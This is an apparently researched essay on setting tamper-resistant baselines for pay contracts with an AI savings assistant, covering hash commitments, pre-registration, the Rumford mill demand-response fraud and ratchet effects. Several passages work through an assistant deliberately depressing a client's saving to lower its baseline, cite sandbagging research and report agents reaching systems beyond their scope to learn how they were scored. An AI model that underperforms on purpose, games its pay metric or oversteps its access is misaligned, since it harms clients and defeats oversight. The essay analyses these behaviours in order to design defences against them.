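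2. They generate a long random number, called a nonce, join it to the file and compute a hash of the two together.
3. They send the hash to a time-stamping service, which adds the date and time and signs the result digitally.
4. They quote the hash in the signed contract and post it in a public registry.
5. They give the file and the nonce to an independent custodian.
6. At settlement, the custodian releases both, anyone who wishes can recompute the hash, and the custodian works out the pay from the locked formula.

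A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a party that has published the hash can't swap the file later. If H is the hash function, r the nonce and m the file, the published commitment is

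c = H(r ‖ m)

where ‖ means that one string follows the other.

The nonce matters when the parties want to keep the file secret. If the file contained only the number 200, anyone could hash every whole number from 0 to 1,000 on a laptop and find the match in a fraction of a second. With a random 256-bit nonce in front, they would have to guess the nonce as well. The parties should also fix the length of the nonce. Otherwise a string ending in 83170 could be a nonce ending in 83 with a baseline of 170, or a nonce ending in 831 with a baseline of 70.

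The custodian has to hold a copy of the file too, because a hash can reveal that someone has changed a file but can't restore a lost one. If the provider held the only copy, it could claim after a bad year to have lost it.

The time stamp has to come from a third party because people can set their own clocks. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, used plans saved in its code repository before the relevant data existed. The researchers released the plans with the code and listed every later deviation they had recorded. That is a good model for a contract, except that Git, the most common system for such repositories, lets users choose the date attached to a saved version. When money depends on the date, someone with no interest in the result should record the hash.

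Registries usually let users update entries, so the contract must say which version determines the assistant's pay, and it should be the one from the day of the lock. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and latest versions of 54 entries on ClinicalTrials.gov, an American registry that keeps every version. Researchers had substantively changed their planned outcomes in 51 of the trials. Many changes were clarifications, but 26 trials had major changes to a primary outcome, such as adding or removing one. In nearly all of the 51 trials, researchers recorded the changes after they had finished collecting the main data or after publication, and in about 90% they disclosed them only in the automatic version history.

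A time-stamped hash shows that a file existed by a given date and hasn't changed since. It doesn't show that the forecast in the file is honest, because a forecaster can hash $170 as easily as $200. It also doesn't show what the forecaster had already seen. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) posted a plan for their own study, *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, but call the study exploratory because they can't prove that they posted the plan before running any analysis. Locking the file also preserves any distortion the assistant has already introduced into the data in the reference window.

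### Committing to several baselines

The hash also doesn't show that the provider time-stamped only one file. The provider could privately prepare three of the formulas from the previous section, have all three hashes time-stamped before the start, and at the end of the year reveal only the formula that gives the lowest baseline.

| Formula | Baseline if only group A's saving falls by $45 | Baseline if only group B's saving falls by $45 |
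|---|---|---|
| Nearest match, adjusted for the gap | $155 | $200 |
| Synthetic control | $170 | $185 |
| Difference-in-differences | $177.50 | $177.50 |
| The one the provider reveals | $155 | $177.50 |

The provider gains $3 a month in one case and $1.50 in the other, compared with a genuine lock on the synthetic control. The file it reveals passes every check because it existed before the start and nobody has changed it.

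The contract that both parties sign should quote the one hash that counts, so that the provider cannot later rely on a different file. It should also state what happens if nobody can produce the file, for instance that the assistant earns nothing for the year. Otherwise the provider could gain by deleting an unfavourable file.

This is harder to prevent when no second party signs, such as when a provider commits to forecasts for trial clients so that it can advertise the results later. In that case, the registry can number all the provider's commitments, require the provider to open every one, and publicly list any that stay closed. This works only if the provider can't register under another name.

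### How pre-registration has worked in research

Researchers often depart from what they registered. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. In 58 of the 67 trials, the article's outcomes differed from those set before the trial began, and the authors hadn't declared the difference. The articles also contained 365 new outcomes that the authors didn't identify as new, about five per trial. The team sent a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals published none, although all five had endorsed a guideline that requires authors to declare such changes.

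Researchers seem to change primary outcomes less often than secondary ones. In *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* (2026), the primary outcomes in the article differed from those in the final registry entry in 8 of 45 trials, and the secondary outcomes differed in 30. This gives some support for rewarding an assistant based on a single welfare measure instead of a dozen.

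The research design closest to a fixed forecast is the interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before an intervention to estimate what would have happened without it. Nguyen, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias*, compared protocols for 44 such studies with the published results. Of the 388 outcomes they could assess, 52% were missing from one of the two documents or had changed between primary and secondary. The researchers who ran the studies gave a reason for only 28% of these discrepancies. The odds of reporting a result in full were 1.06 times as high when it favoured the intervention (95% interval 0.74 to 1.53), so it is unclear whether researchers were selecting favourable results.

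Whether registration reduces selective reporting seems to depend on how detailed it is. Brodeur and colleagues checked 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in economics for an excess just past the threshold for statistical significance, which picking favourable analyses would produce. They found no evidence that registration alone reduced this excess. It was smaller, at least around the 5% threshold, when researchers had also registered a detailed analysis plan. But only 44 articles had such a plan, and the researchers who chose to write one may have been more careful anyway. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit might not last if journals made plans compulsory.

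Evidence from psychology is mixed. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 others and found no difference in how often results were significant. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with 960 participants on average versus 537. But in parapsychology, Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, report significant results in 16% of preregistered studies and 46.6% of those that were not preregistered. Preregistration was not assigned at random in either comparison.

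The results are probably weak partly because few people check. In Ofosu and Posner's survey, only 39% of plan users said that a journal reviewer had ever mentioned their plan. Checking is also slow. Goldacre's team spent between one and seven hours on each trial. *RegCheck* (2026) presents a tool for comparing registrations with papers, which may make checking easier. A client is even less likely to check than a reviewer. If the baseline is $10 too low, the client overpays by $24 over a year, which is hardly enough to justify spending an afternoon checking the contract.

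The custodian should therefore calculate the pay without waiting for a complaint. In research, most of these departures occur when the people who made the plan write up the results. A provider that never does the calculation can't depart from the plan in this way. This is an inference from research, since none of these studies looked at contracts that a custodian settles.

### When the parties may revise the baseline

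Sticking to a bad plan can also be a mistake. One journal editor told Goldacre's team that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship", and that some pre-specified outcomes had turned out to be wrong. *COMPare* replies that the guideline allows changes as long as the authors declare them. Declaring a change may be enough for readers, who can discount the result, but it doesn't settle how much the client owes.

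Each party might request a revision only when the change would benefit it, which would bias the baseline. Suppose the correct baseline is $200 and the locked forecast is equally likely to be $170 or $230, so the errors cancel on average. If the provider can have a $230 forecast corrected to $200 but nobody corrects a $170 forecast, the average baseline falls to $185 and an idle assistant earns an average of $3 a month.

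*"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) treats a departure from a plan as selective reporting and defines a "deviation set", the set of possible data that would lead the researcher to report the unplanned analysis. Once the set is explicit, statisticians can correct for the selection. A contract can go further and specify this set when the baseline is locked. For example, it could require an independent forecaster to issue a new baseline if average saving across all the donors moves by more than $50 in either direction. Neither party should control the trigger, and it should work in both directions.

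The locked plan can also specify fallbacks. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, one statistical model failed to produce a stable answer in some experiments, so the researchers used a fallback they had registered. The parties could similarly name a reserve donor group in case one of the original groups stops reporting.

### Should the assistant see its baseline?

The parties could lock the baseline and still keep it secret until settlement. With a fixed forecast and no floor, secrecy achieves little, because the baseline doesn't affect the reward for saving an extra dollar.

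Secrecy is more useful when there is a threshold, like the yearly one described earlier, where one dollar in December could be worth $44.40 to the assistant. If the assistant knows the baseline only to within a standard deviation of $20 a month, or $240 over the year, that dollar raises its chance of reaching the threshold by at most 0.17 percentage points, which is worth about 7 cents. Secrecy can also stop a provider from turning away clients with high baselines, if the custodian reveals the baseline only after the provider has accepted the client. With a synthetic control, an assistant that doesn't know which groups are donors can't single them out.

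Keeping the baseline secret from the assistant may be difficult. Suppose the assistant receives 20% of any savings above the baseline. If the client saves $250 and the assistant receives $10, the baseline must be 250 − 10/0.2 = $200, so a single monthly payment reveals it. Yearly settlement avoids this, but an assistant with access to the client's bank records can make its own forecast, which will probably be close if it knows the method. It might also search for the baseline file. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had reached systems beyond their permitted scope, apparently to learn how they were scored. The custodian should therefore keep the baseline and the scoring code where the assistant has no access.

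A secret baseline also weakens the incentive to do good work, because the provider has to decide how much computing to use on a client without knowing whether it can reach the threshold. Under a linear rule, the extra dollar still earns the provider 20 cents. But the same uncertainty of $20 a month gives its yearly pay a standard deviation of $48, when the provider of a useful assistant expects to earn $120. The provider may ask for a larger share to cover the risk.

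The more serious problem is that nobody can object to a mistake. If the forecaster types $230 instead of $200, the provider loses $72 over the year because of an error it would have noticed at once. Too low a figure costs the client money in the same way. Disclosure afterwards isn't guaranteed either. When Ofosu and Posner asked researchers to share plans they had registered privately, only 58% agreed.

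Each party could appoint a reviewer who sees the baseline before the lock, can object to it, and may not pass it on. The contract would make the method public and require the custodian to release the baseline figure at settlement. If the provider will share the losses in bad years, a linear payment with a public baseline is simpler, because the assistant then gains little from knowing the figure and there is hardly any reason to hide it.

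## What if the agent acts before the baseline is locked?

If the savings assistant lowers the client's saving during the reference window, the custodian will keep that low baseline locked all year. Something very similar happened in 2007 at a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, and it cost New England's electricity customers more than $3 million.

### The Rumford paper mill

Grid operators pay some large customers to use less electricity when demand is high, an arrangement called demand response. The payment depends on how far the customer's metered use falls below its baseline, so a customer gains from a baseline that is too high. The signs are the reverse of those in the savings example.

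The main record of the case is *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity markets in the United States. ISO New England, the regional grid operator, was paying for cuts in electricity drawn from the grid on weekdays between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. It calculated a new customer's first baseline from the electricity the customer drew over its first five business days in the programme.

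The Rumford mill used about 95 megawatts (MW) when fully operational and normally produced most of this with its own generator. A consulting firm, Competitive Energy Services, proposed turning the generator down during the five days and buying from the grid instead. The mill did this on 24, 25, 26, 27 and 30 July. Shortly before 7 each morning its grid purchases rose to 30–45 MW, and at 6 each evening they fell back to 5–10 MW. The mill and the consultants expected the extra purchases to cost about $120,000. Richard Silkman, who ran the consulting firm, told the mill that it could earn this back within a week.

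On 31 July the mill ran its generator as usual. Against the new baseline, this looked like a large cut in demand, and ISO New England paid $36,193.37 for the day. The mill kept 85% of the payments, so four such days would have covered its costs. By February 2008 ISO New England had paid $3,336,964.63, although the mill had never cut its demand for the programme.

### Why the first baseline lasted

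The operator updated each customer's baseline daily, using a weighted average of the previous baseline and the day's meter reading. It left out every day on which it had accepted the customer's offer to cut demand, because counting those days would have lowered the baseline of a customer who really did use less. The savings assistant makes its own target harder in the same way under a rolling baseline.

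The mill exploited the exception by offering a cut almost every weekday at $50 per megawatt-hour, the lowest price the programme allowed. Market prices were nearly always higher, so the operator accepted nearly every offer, and the inflated baseline hardly changed.

If every day had counted instead, with each new reading weighted at 10%, the inflation would have shrunk by a tenth each day, and the payments would have totaled about ten times the first day's, or $362,000. The scheme would still have made money, but freezing the baseline made it about nine times as profitable.

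At a second Maine mill in the same programme, the baseline did not stay frozen. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016), Lincoln Paper and Tissue turned its generator down by 3 MW during the five days used to set its baseline, at a cost of about $10,000. The operator paid $5,015.36 for the first day. Over the following months, the operator didn't accept Lincoln's offers on seven days, mostly because Lincoln had missed the deadline. Lincoln's baseline dropped from 19.39 to 17.73 MW, a fall of more than half the 3 MW.

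The operator itself once helped preserve Rumford's false baseline. After a generator outage in November 2007, it advised the consultants to reset the baseline to its July level, without knowing how the mill had produced that level. A custodian who accurately restores a locked baseline file could also preserve a false baseline.

### The defence and the penalties

The consultants contested the finding of fraud. They argued that no rule told customers how to run a generator during the five days, and they challenged anyone to define a "normal" baseline for a mill whose trade with the grid changed from hour to hour. They blamed the programme's fixed minimum price, because the baseline would have adjusted without it. They also said they couldn't have deceived the operator because it had the meter readings, and that the mill had earned its money by offering capacity, much as nuclear plants collect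 capacity payments for running as they would anyway.

The commission's enforcement staff replied that this programme paid for actual cuts, not for being available. The commission agreed that there had been a fraud and found that turning down a cheaper generator only in those hours "served no legitimate purpose". It fined the firm $7.5 million and ordered it to give up the $166,841.13 it had received. FERC's separate *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) fined Silkman himself $1.25 million.

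The argument about a normal baseline was weak in this case because the mill's purchases jumped at 7 and dropped at 6 on each of the five days. The same argument would be harder to dismiss for a household. If an assistant lets a few subscriptions renew before the baseline is locked, the bank statements will look like those of any forgetful person. The commission also had an e-mail discussing the plan's expected cost, and a client is unlikely to find similar evidence.

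The mill settled under FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013). It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud, and it agreed to repay $2,836,419.08 and pay a $10 million penalty. Because the mill was bankrupt, the commission accepted $3,036,419.08 in total, of which only $200,000 was a penalty. Lincoln refused to pay a $5 million penalty, and the commission sued in December 2013. Lincoln was in liquidation by April 2016, when a court rejected its motion to dismiss. It settled soon afterwards by letting the commission claim against whatever assets remained. The commission also had to sue the consultants, and they settled in 2020. A small AI provider could likewise go out of business before anyone collected a penalty, so a contract shouldn't rely on penalties alone.

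### When distorting the window pays

Suppose the assistant lowers the client's saving by d dollars a month for m months of a reference window that lasts L months. The average over the window, and therefore the baseline, falls by dm/L. Over a contract of T months, the assistant gains

k × T × dm/L

If the agent lowers saving by $100 a month for the three months before a 12-month contract, it earns 0.2 × 12 × $100 × 3/3 = $240 from doing so when the baseline window is three months. With a 12-month window, it earns 0.2 × 12 × $100 × 3/12 = $60.

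Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the assistant gives up. On a free trial it gives up nothing, so the distortion pays unless the expected penalty is larger than the gain. If it already receives 20% of the client's saving above an earlier baseline, with no floor, the harm costs it kdm, or $60 here. Its net gain is then

kdm(T/L − 1)

which is positive only if the contract is longer than the window.

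| Length of window | Fall in baseline | Gain after a free trial | Net gain if already earning 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $100 | $240 | $180 |
| 6 months | $50 | $120 | $60 |
| 12 months | $25 | $60 | $0 |
| 24 months | $12.50 | $30 | −$30 |

The client loses more than the assistant gains. After a free trial with a three-month window, the client loses $300 before the contract begins and then overpays by $240. At Rumford the contract was far longer than the window, with five days of readings determining the payments for about 130 weekdays.

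A long window reduces the gain only if the assistant is present for a small part of it. If the assistant can depress every month, m equals L and the two cancel, so the gain is $240 however long the window is. A longer window would still require the assistant to keep up the harm for longer and give the client more time to notice.

The window can also be shorter than it looks. California's grid operator averages a customer's use over ten recent days, then multiplies the result by an adjustment factor meant to capture recent changes. Muthirayan and colleagues identify this factor as the main reason customers gain by inflating their baselines. Suppose the contract in the savings example averages 12 months and then rescales the result to match the latest month. One bad final month at $100 would then lower the baseline to $100 and earn the assistant $240.

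### A battery controller that found the strategy

Rumford's plan came from a consultant, but ordinary cost-minimising software can produce the same kind of plan. In *Model Predictive Control-Based Battery Scheduling and Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines* (2019), Ellman and Xiao simulated a house in Honolulu with solar panels and two home batteries. The house was in a programme that paid for using less grid electricity between 5 and 9 p.m. on days when the utility called for cuts. The baseline was the house's average evening use on previous days without a call.

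The controller's only objective was to minimise the household's expected bill after programme payments. It planned 35 days ahead without knowing which days would bring a call. Its instructions did not mention manipulating the baseline, but it learned to draw more power on ordinary evenings, when doing so would raise later payments.

| | No programme | $2 per kW a month | $10 per kW a month |
|---|---|---|---|
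| Average evening use in the baseline | 0.1 kW | 1.1 kW | 4.8 kW |
| Average evening use when called | 0.1 kW | −0.4 kW | −1.7 kW |
| Apparent reduction | 0.0 kW | 1.5 kW | 6.4 kW |
| Share due to inflated baseline | none | 66% | 73% |

Negative use means the house sent power to the grid. The controller made some real cuts, but about two-thirds of the reduction at the lower price came from extra use on other evenings. That share ranged from 3% in January to 94% in October.

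These inflation percentages depend partly on the battery schedule that Ellman and Xiao chose for the case without the programme. Many schedules give the same bill but different evening use, and they picked a simple one that empties the battery into the house. Their simulated baseline also kept updating rather than being locked. However, the incentive to inflate the baseline would be just as strong before a lock if the controller's planning horizon covered both the reference window and the payments that followed. Ellman and Xiao point out that a household could manipulate its baseline this way without knowing it.

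The result isn't limited to batteries. *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (Wang and Tang, 2020) proves that a customer who maximises its payoff under an averaged baseline uses at least as much electricity as normal on ordinary days, and no more than normal on days with a call. The paper also lists the averaging windows that American grid operators use. PJM, which covers much of the eastern United States, averages the highest four of the last five weekdays, so one inflated day can count for a quarter of the baseline. California averages all of the last ten, so one day counts for a tenth.

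### Renewal and the ratchet effect

Even if the first baseline was set honestly, the problem returns when the contract comes up for renewal, because the assistant has been at work all year and the obvious data for the next baseline are its own results.

Suppose the client would save $200 a month without the assistant, the assistant can raise this to $250, and the contract runs for two years. The first year's baseline is $200. The second year's baseline is the client's average monthly saving over the last three months of the first year. The table compares three plans, all of which bring saving to $250 a month throughout the second year.

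| Plan for the last three months of year 1 | Client saves in those months | Pay, year 1 | Baseline, year 2 | Pay, year 2 | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working | $250 | $120 | $250 | $0 | $120 |
| Do nothing | $200 | $90 | $200 | $120 | $210 |
| Do harm | $100 | $30 | $100 | $360 | $390 |

The assistant earns more than three times as much by harming the client as by working steadily. Even if the client has a 50% chance of leaving after the first year, harming them still earns an expected $210, compared with $120 for steady work.

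If the second baseline uses all 12 months of the first year, each plan pays $120 in total. The contract is then as long as the window, so the assistant loses as much from the harm in the first year as it earns from it in the second. But it has no reason to prefer steady work, because each improvement earns money only until the next baseline includes it. With a monthly floor, the harmful plan again pays more, at $180, because the assistant no longer pays for the bad months.

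Economists call this the ratchet effect, because good performance pushes the target up and makes it hard to bring down again. It was a familiar problem in Soviet planning, where a factory that beat its quota could expect a higher one. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed a target that moves part of the way towards each year's result. Suppose the baseline closes a fraction g of the gap every year, the contract renews indefinitely, and the annual interest rate is r. An extra dollar saved this year, and this year only, earns the assistant k now, but it raises next year's baseline by g, the following year's by g(1 − g), and so on. After discounting, the assistant keeps

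k × r/(r + g)

With k = 0.2, an interest rate of 10% and g = ½, the agent keeps about 3.3 cents of the dollar instead of 20. A slower ratchet preserves more of the incentive, but the target then takes longer to reflect real changes in the client's life.

Weitzman's rule adjusts the target mechanically. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) instead studies a planner who doesn't know how productive a firm is and revises the incentives after seeing its output. A productive firm may hold back at first so that the planner mistakes it for an unproductive one. This problem arises because the planner can't commit in advance to ignoring what it learns. Locking one year's baseline doesn't solve it, because that doesn't commit the planner to anything about the next year's.

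The parties could promise to keep the original baseline through several renewals. This restores the incentive for steady work, but a forecast of what the client would have saved becomes less reliable every year. A synthetic control may suit renewals better. The parties can keep the weights they fitted before the assistant first started work and update the baseline with new data from the donors, so that the assistant's own results never enter it. A provider with many customers could use randomly held-out clients for the same purpose.

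### Do AI models underperform on purpose?

An AI agent might deliberately perform poorly during a reference window if it worked out that a poor result would benefit it later. Researchers call this "sandbagging" when it happens on a test. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave language models a multiplication test along with files stating that a score above 50% would lead the developers to remove the model's arithmetic ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 34% under this threat and 99% without it. It underperformed even when the researchers gave it no goal to protect.

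Models can also control how far they underperform. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) showed that developers can prompt or train models to hit a chosen score on a capability test. This control would be useful to an agent trying to lower its baseline, because a baseline that is $30 too low arouses less suspicion than one that is $150 too low. In that study, though, the researchers set the target score.

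Training can reduce such behavior. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) taught OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert action. The rate of covert actions, including sandbagging, fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. They caution that the models sometimes recognized they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

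None of these experiments involved pay or a baseline, and newer models have since replaced all the ones tested. The experiments show that some models could underperform strategically by 2024, but not how often an agent would do so when handling a household's accounts. The agent would have to know that the baseline was not yet locked and that low results now would lead to higher pay later. It might learn this by reading the contract in the client's e-mail.

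The provider can produce the same result without the model deceiving anyone. It could run a cheaper, weaker model in the last quarter before renewal and bring back the better one afterwards. This corresponds to the plan in the renewal table to do nothing for three months, which raises total pay from $120 to $210, and it also saves computing costs.

### Moving the window out of reach

The simplest remedy is to use data from before the agent had access. ISO New England measured Rumford's demand after the mill had joined the programme, when everyone involved knew which days would count. Older meter data existed, and Silkman's plan could not have affected data from before he first approached the mill's owner in the spring of 2007. For the savings assistant, the baseline window should close before the client's first contact with the provider, not just before the contract starts.

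The baseline can still be reconstructed from records that predate the agent's access, but only if those records are reliable and nobody with an interest in the baseline can edit them. It also requires that no earlier agent had the same interest. If a client moves from a provider's free assistant to its paid one, the free one was already acting during the period the older records cover. The client may also change their behavior once they know an assistant is coming, and a cut-off date based on the agent's access won't exclude that change.

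A longer window reduces the gain proportionally but includes older data. The parties could also average only the client's best nine months out of 12, so that three depressed months would drop out. If monthly saving is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $50, this average comes out about $20 too high without any manipulation, so the contract would have to subtract $20. An assistant that ruins three months could still lower the baseline by roughly $20 a month, which is worth $48 a year to it. But it couldn't gain more by making those months worse. Under a plain average, lowering saving by $200 instead of $100 in those months would raise its gain from $60 to $120.

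Choosing the baseline window at random protects the client no better, on average, than using all the months. Suppose a lottery picks three of the past 12 months after they are over, and the assistant harmed the client in three of the 12. The window then contains an average of 0.75 harmed months, so the baseline falls by an average of $25 and the assistant's expected gain is $60, the same as if the parties had averaged all 12 months. The random window is also noisier, with a standard error of about $29 compared with $14.

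Choosing months at random helps when measurement is expensive. If W came from a long monthly interview about the client's health, the parties could hold interviews in three randomly chosen months out of 12 and deter manipulation as well as they would by interviewing every month. This works only if the agent can't predict which months will be chosen or tell an interview month from any other. At Rumford, by contrast, everyone knew the five dates in advance.

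### Self-reported baselines and random exclusion

The self-reported baselines described earlier, which the grid operator checks on customers it randomly leaves out, need no reference window. But when electricity use is uncertain and the penalty is squared, customers still overstate their baselines somewhat.

A formula from Muthirayan and colleagues shows how much. As before, α is the chance of being called and πʳ the reward per kilowatt-hour. Let s measure how strongly the customer's use responds to price, and λ how lenient the penalty is. With quadratic benefits and penalties, the expected overstatement is

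(s + λ) × απʳ/(1 − α)

A customer who is called really cuts back by sπʳ. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the overstatement as a fraction of the real cut:

(1 + λ/s) × α/(1 − α)

Even with the harshest possible penalty, which makes λ nearly zero, this fraction is α/(1 − α). It is 11% if the operator calls a tenth of its customers and 900% if it calls nine-tenths. The overstatement remains because a customer who isn't called can use extra electricity to match the false report.

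The scheme therefore needs many more customers than the operator uses at one time. At α = 0.1, it has to recruit ten groups, each able to supply the whole cut. It also has to keep honest customers from losing money, since their use varies and even an accurate report will lead to some penalties. Muthirayan and colleagues allow a margin of error within which customers pay nothing. This makes joining worthwhile, but it can increase the overstatement by up to the width of the margin.

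An AI assistant would differ because it has no access to the accounts of clients whom the parties exclude by lot. If the provider reports the baselines, the assistant can't make those clients' saving match a false report, so a harsh penalty could push the distortion towards zero. This is an inference from the formula, and it fails if the provider can influence the excluded clients by other means. The penalty would still have to be very large if the provider served most of its clients, and household saving varies enough that honest providers would often pay it.

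### Strategic behavior when assigning the agent

Data from the reference window can also determine who gets an agent. For instance, a charity might offer a free assistant to households whose average saving over three months is below $150. Households slightly above that limit then have a reason to save less. Harris, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproof Decision-Making in Panel Data Settings and Beyond*, study this problem for panel data (repeated measurements of the same people or places). They cite a real case in which managers of Zara clothing shops misreported their stock to headquarters to increase local sales.

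In the model, each unit can alter its record before the intervention, but only within a known limit. A rule is strategyproof if every unit still receives the treatment that is best for the decision maker. Under the model's assumptions, such a rule always exists when the choice is between treatment and no treatment. The rule moves the threshold by the largest possible distortion. If households can lower their average by at most $30, the charity lowers the line from $150 to $120. A household that really saves $155 can only get down to $125, so it can't qualify.

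A household that really saves $140 now has to lower its saving to qualify, even though the charity wants it to have the assistant. The rule makes the right assignments, but it doesn't stop households from distorting their records, and it can even require deserving households to do so.

With three or more options, a strategyproof rule may not exist. Suppose the charity wants to give a full assistant to households that save between $140 and $160, a basic one to those that save more, and none to those that save less. Every household prefers the full assistant. A household that saves $150 can produce any record from $120 to $180, while households below $140 can produce records up to $170 and those above $160 can produce records down to $130. Every record the $150 household can produce is therefore also available to a household that should get a basic assistant or none, so the records can't be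 used to tell them apart.

Harris and colleagues also need past data from units that received treatments at random and had no reason to manipulate their records. They assume that a small number of hidden traits drive outcomes before and after treatment. On 18 months of product sales data, their rule for two options did better than one that ignored manipulation, even when they set the wrong limit on how far units could alter their records.

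Their solution doesn't work for pay. If the assistant can depress the baseline by at most $25, the parties could add $25 to whatever they measure. An assistant that manipulates as much as it can would then face an accurate baseline, but an honest one would lose $5 a month. Every assistant would therefore have a reason to do the full amount of harm. Moving a threshold works for a yes-or-no decision because a distortion too small to cross it gains nothing, whereas under k(W − B) each dollar taken off the baseline earns the assistant 20 cents a month.

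## What if people or comparison groups react to the agent?

The reference window can give the wrong baseline even if the assistant has done nothing and nobody is cheating. Suppose the client saves $200 in each of two months, then hears that an assistant will start next month, relaxes, and saves only $140. The three-month average falls to $180. If the client would have kept saving $200 without the assistant, they overpay it by 0.2 × $20 = $4 a month, or $48 over the year. If they were only postponing a $60 pension payment until the assistant's first month, the assistant also collects 20% of that payment, or $12.

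Methods for estimating the no-agent outcome usually rule this out by assumption. Wang, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Synthetic Control Method*, state the assumption of "no anticipation" for a synthetic control: until the treatment begins, the treated unit's outcome is what it would have been without treatment. If T₀ is the last month before the assistant starts and Wₜ(0) is the no-agent outcome in month t, the condition is

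Wₜ = Wₜ(0) for every month t up to T₀

It fails in the client's last month, when W is $140 and W(0) is $200.

The reaction can also raise the baseline instead. A client who is embarrassed about some forgotten subscriptions may cancel them before the assistant sees the accounts. If saving rises to $260 in the last month, the baseline becomes $220, and the assistant earns $4 a month less than it would with the true baseline of $200.

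### The dip before job training

A well-known example of a misleading reference window comes from job training. In *The Early History of Program Evaluation and the U.S. Department of Labor*, Ashenfelter (2014) recalls evaluating a large federal training programme in the early 1970s by linking its records to Social Security earnings data. Participants' earnings tended to fall sharply just before they entered the programme, so the estimated benefit depended on which months counted as "before".

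Smith (1996), in *Three Essays on the Economics of Evaluating Social Programs*, reports work with James Heckman on earnings after this dip. They used an experiment in which a lottery kept some applicants out of a later training programme. Those applicants' average earnings returned to their old level within six months without the training, then rose above it for every group except adult men. Comparing participants' earnings before and after training therefore makes the programme look better than it is.

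The same mistake could occur in a savings contract. Suppose a client saves $200, $140 and $80 in the three months before the assistant starts, so the baseline is $140. Without any help, monthly saving then rises by $20 each month until it returns to $200 in the sixth month. An assistant that does nothing would earn $84 over the year.

The dip in earnings before job training seems to come mostly from who signs up and when, rather than from people working less because they expect training. Heckman and Smith (1999), in *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation*, find that changes in labour force status drive participation, and Smith's summary highlights the recently unemployed. People may likewise look for a savings assistant after a few bad months.

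A comparison group doesn't necessarily correct this. Smith tried two groups of people who were eligible for the programme, one from the same local labour markets as the participants. Difference-in-differences still tended to overstate the benefit with both groups, mainly because their earnings didn't grow afterwards as the excluded applicants' did. Heckman and Smith greatly reduced the bias by matching people on their estimated probability of participating. For the savings contract, this suggests that if the client has recently lost a job, the donors should be people who have too, even if other households match the client's average saving more closely.

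Ashenfelter concluded that random assignment was the only transparent and credible solution. It works here because people who lose the lottery have been through the same dip as those who win it.

### Reactions to a law before it passes

Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, study a case where people probably did react in advance. Some American states capped punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award to punish serious misconduct. The caps made practising medicine there less risky, and the number of doctors began rising well before they took effect.

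Their model lets today's outcome depend on expectations about later periods:

yₜ = λ₀dₜ + λ₁Eₜ[dₜ₊₁] + λ₂Eₜ[dₜ₊₂] + … + eₜ

Here yₜ is the outcome, dₜ is 1 if the treatment is in force at time t and 0 otherwise, and Eₜ is what people expect at time t. The coefficient λ₀ is the immediate effect, λ₁ is the effect of expecting the treatment one period from now, and eₜ is noise. Most studies set every coefficient except λ₀ to zero. For the client who relaxed in the last month, λ₁ is −$60.

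Malani and Reif used counts of doctors in high-risk specialties from 1980 to 2001 to compare states that adopted a cap with states that didn't, from five years before adoption to four years after. Ignoring anticipation, they estimated that a cap raised the number of doctors by 1.1%. Allowing for it, they estimated an increase of 1.5% to 2.6%, with a further effect of 0.9% to 1.9% in each of the two years before the cap. The estimate that ignores anticipation is smaller because its "before" period already includes some of the increase.

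They acknowledge that a rise before adoption doesn't prove anticipation, because the states with caps might have been attracting doctors for some other reason. One of their arguments against this is that doctors' lobbies had concentrated on other reforms. Doctors also had plenty of warning. In Pennsylvania, the two largest newspapers ran 84 articles mentioning tort reform in the four years before the state's cap. A later study of a different kind of cap, *Damage Caps and the Labor Supply of Physicians* (2016), found no evidence of an overall increase in doctors, so the general effect of such laws is still in doubt.

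People can also react in the opposite direction to the policy's effect. Malani and Reif cite landowners who killed endangered animals before a law restricted building on land where those animals lived. A baseline from the months of those killings would have made the law look better at protecting animals than it was.

The right baseline depends on why the outcome changed before the start, as well as how much. If the client saved $140 in the last month because they were expecting help, the no-agent outcome is $200. If they saved less because their rent went up permanently by $60, the no-agent outcome is $140, and even the three-month average of $180 is too high. The savings figures are the same in both cases, so the parties need other evidence, such as the lease, before they lock the baseline.

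### Ending the window before the announcement

If the client is reacting to news of the assistant, the parties can end the reference window before the news arrives, which researchers call backdating. *Tree-based Synthetic Control Methods* (2019) says the treatment date should move if an announcement or anticipation has effects of its own. In the example, this removes the $140 month and gives a baseline of $200.

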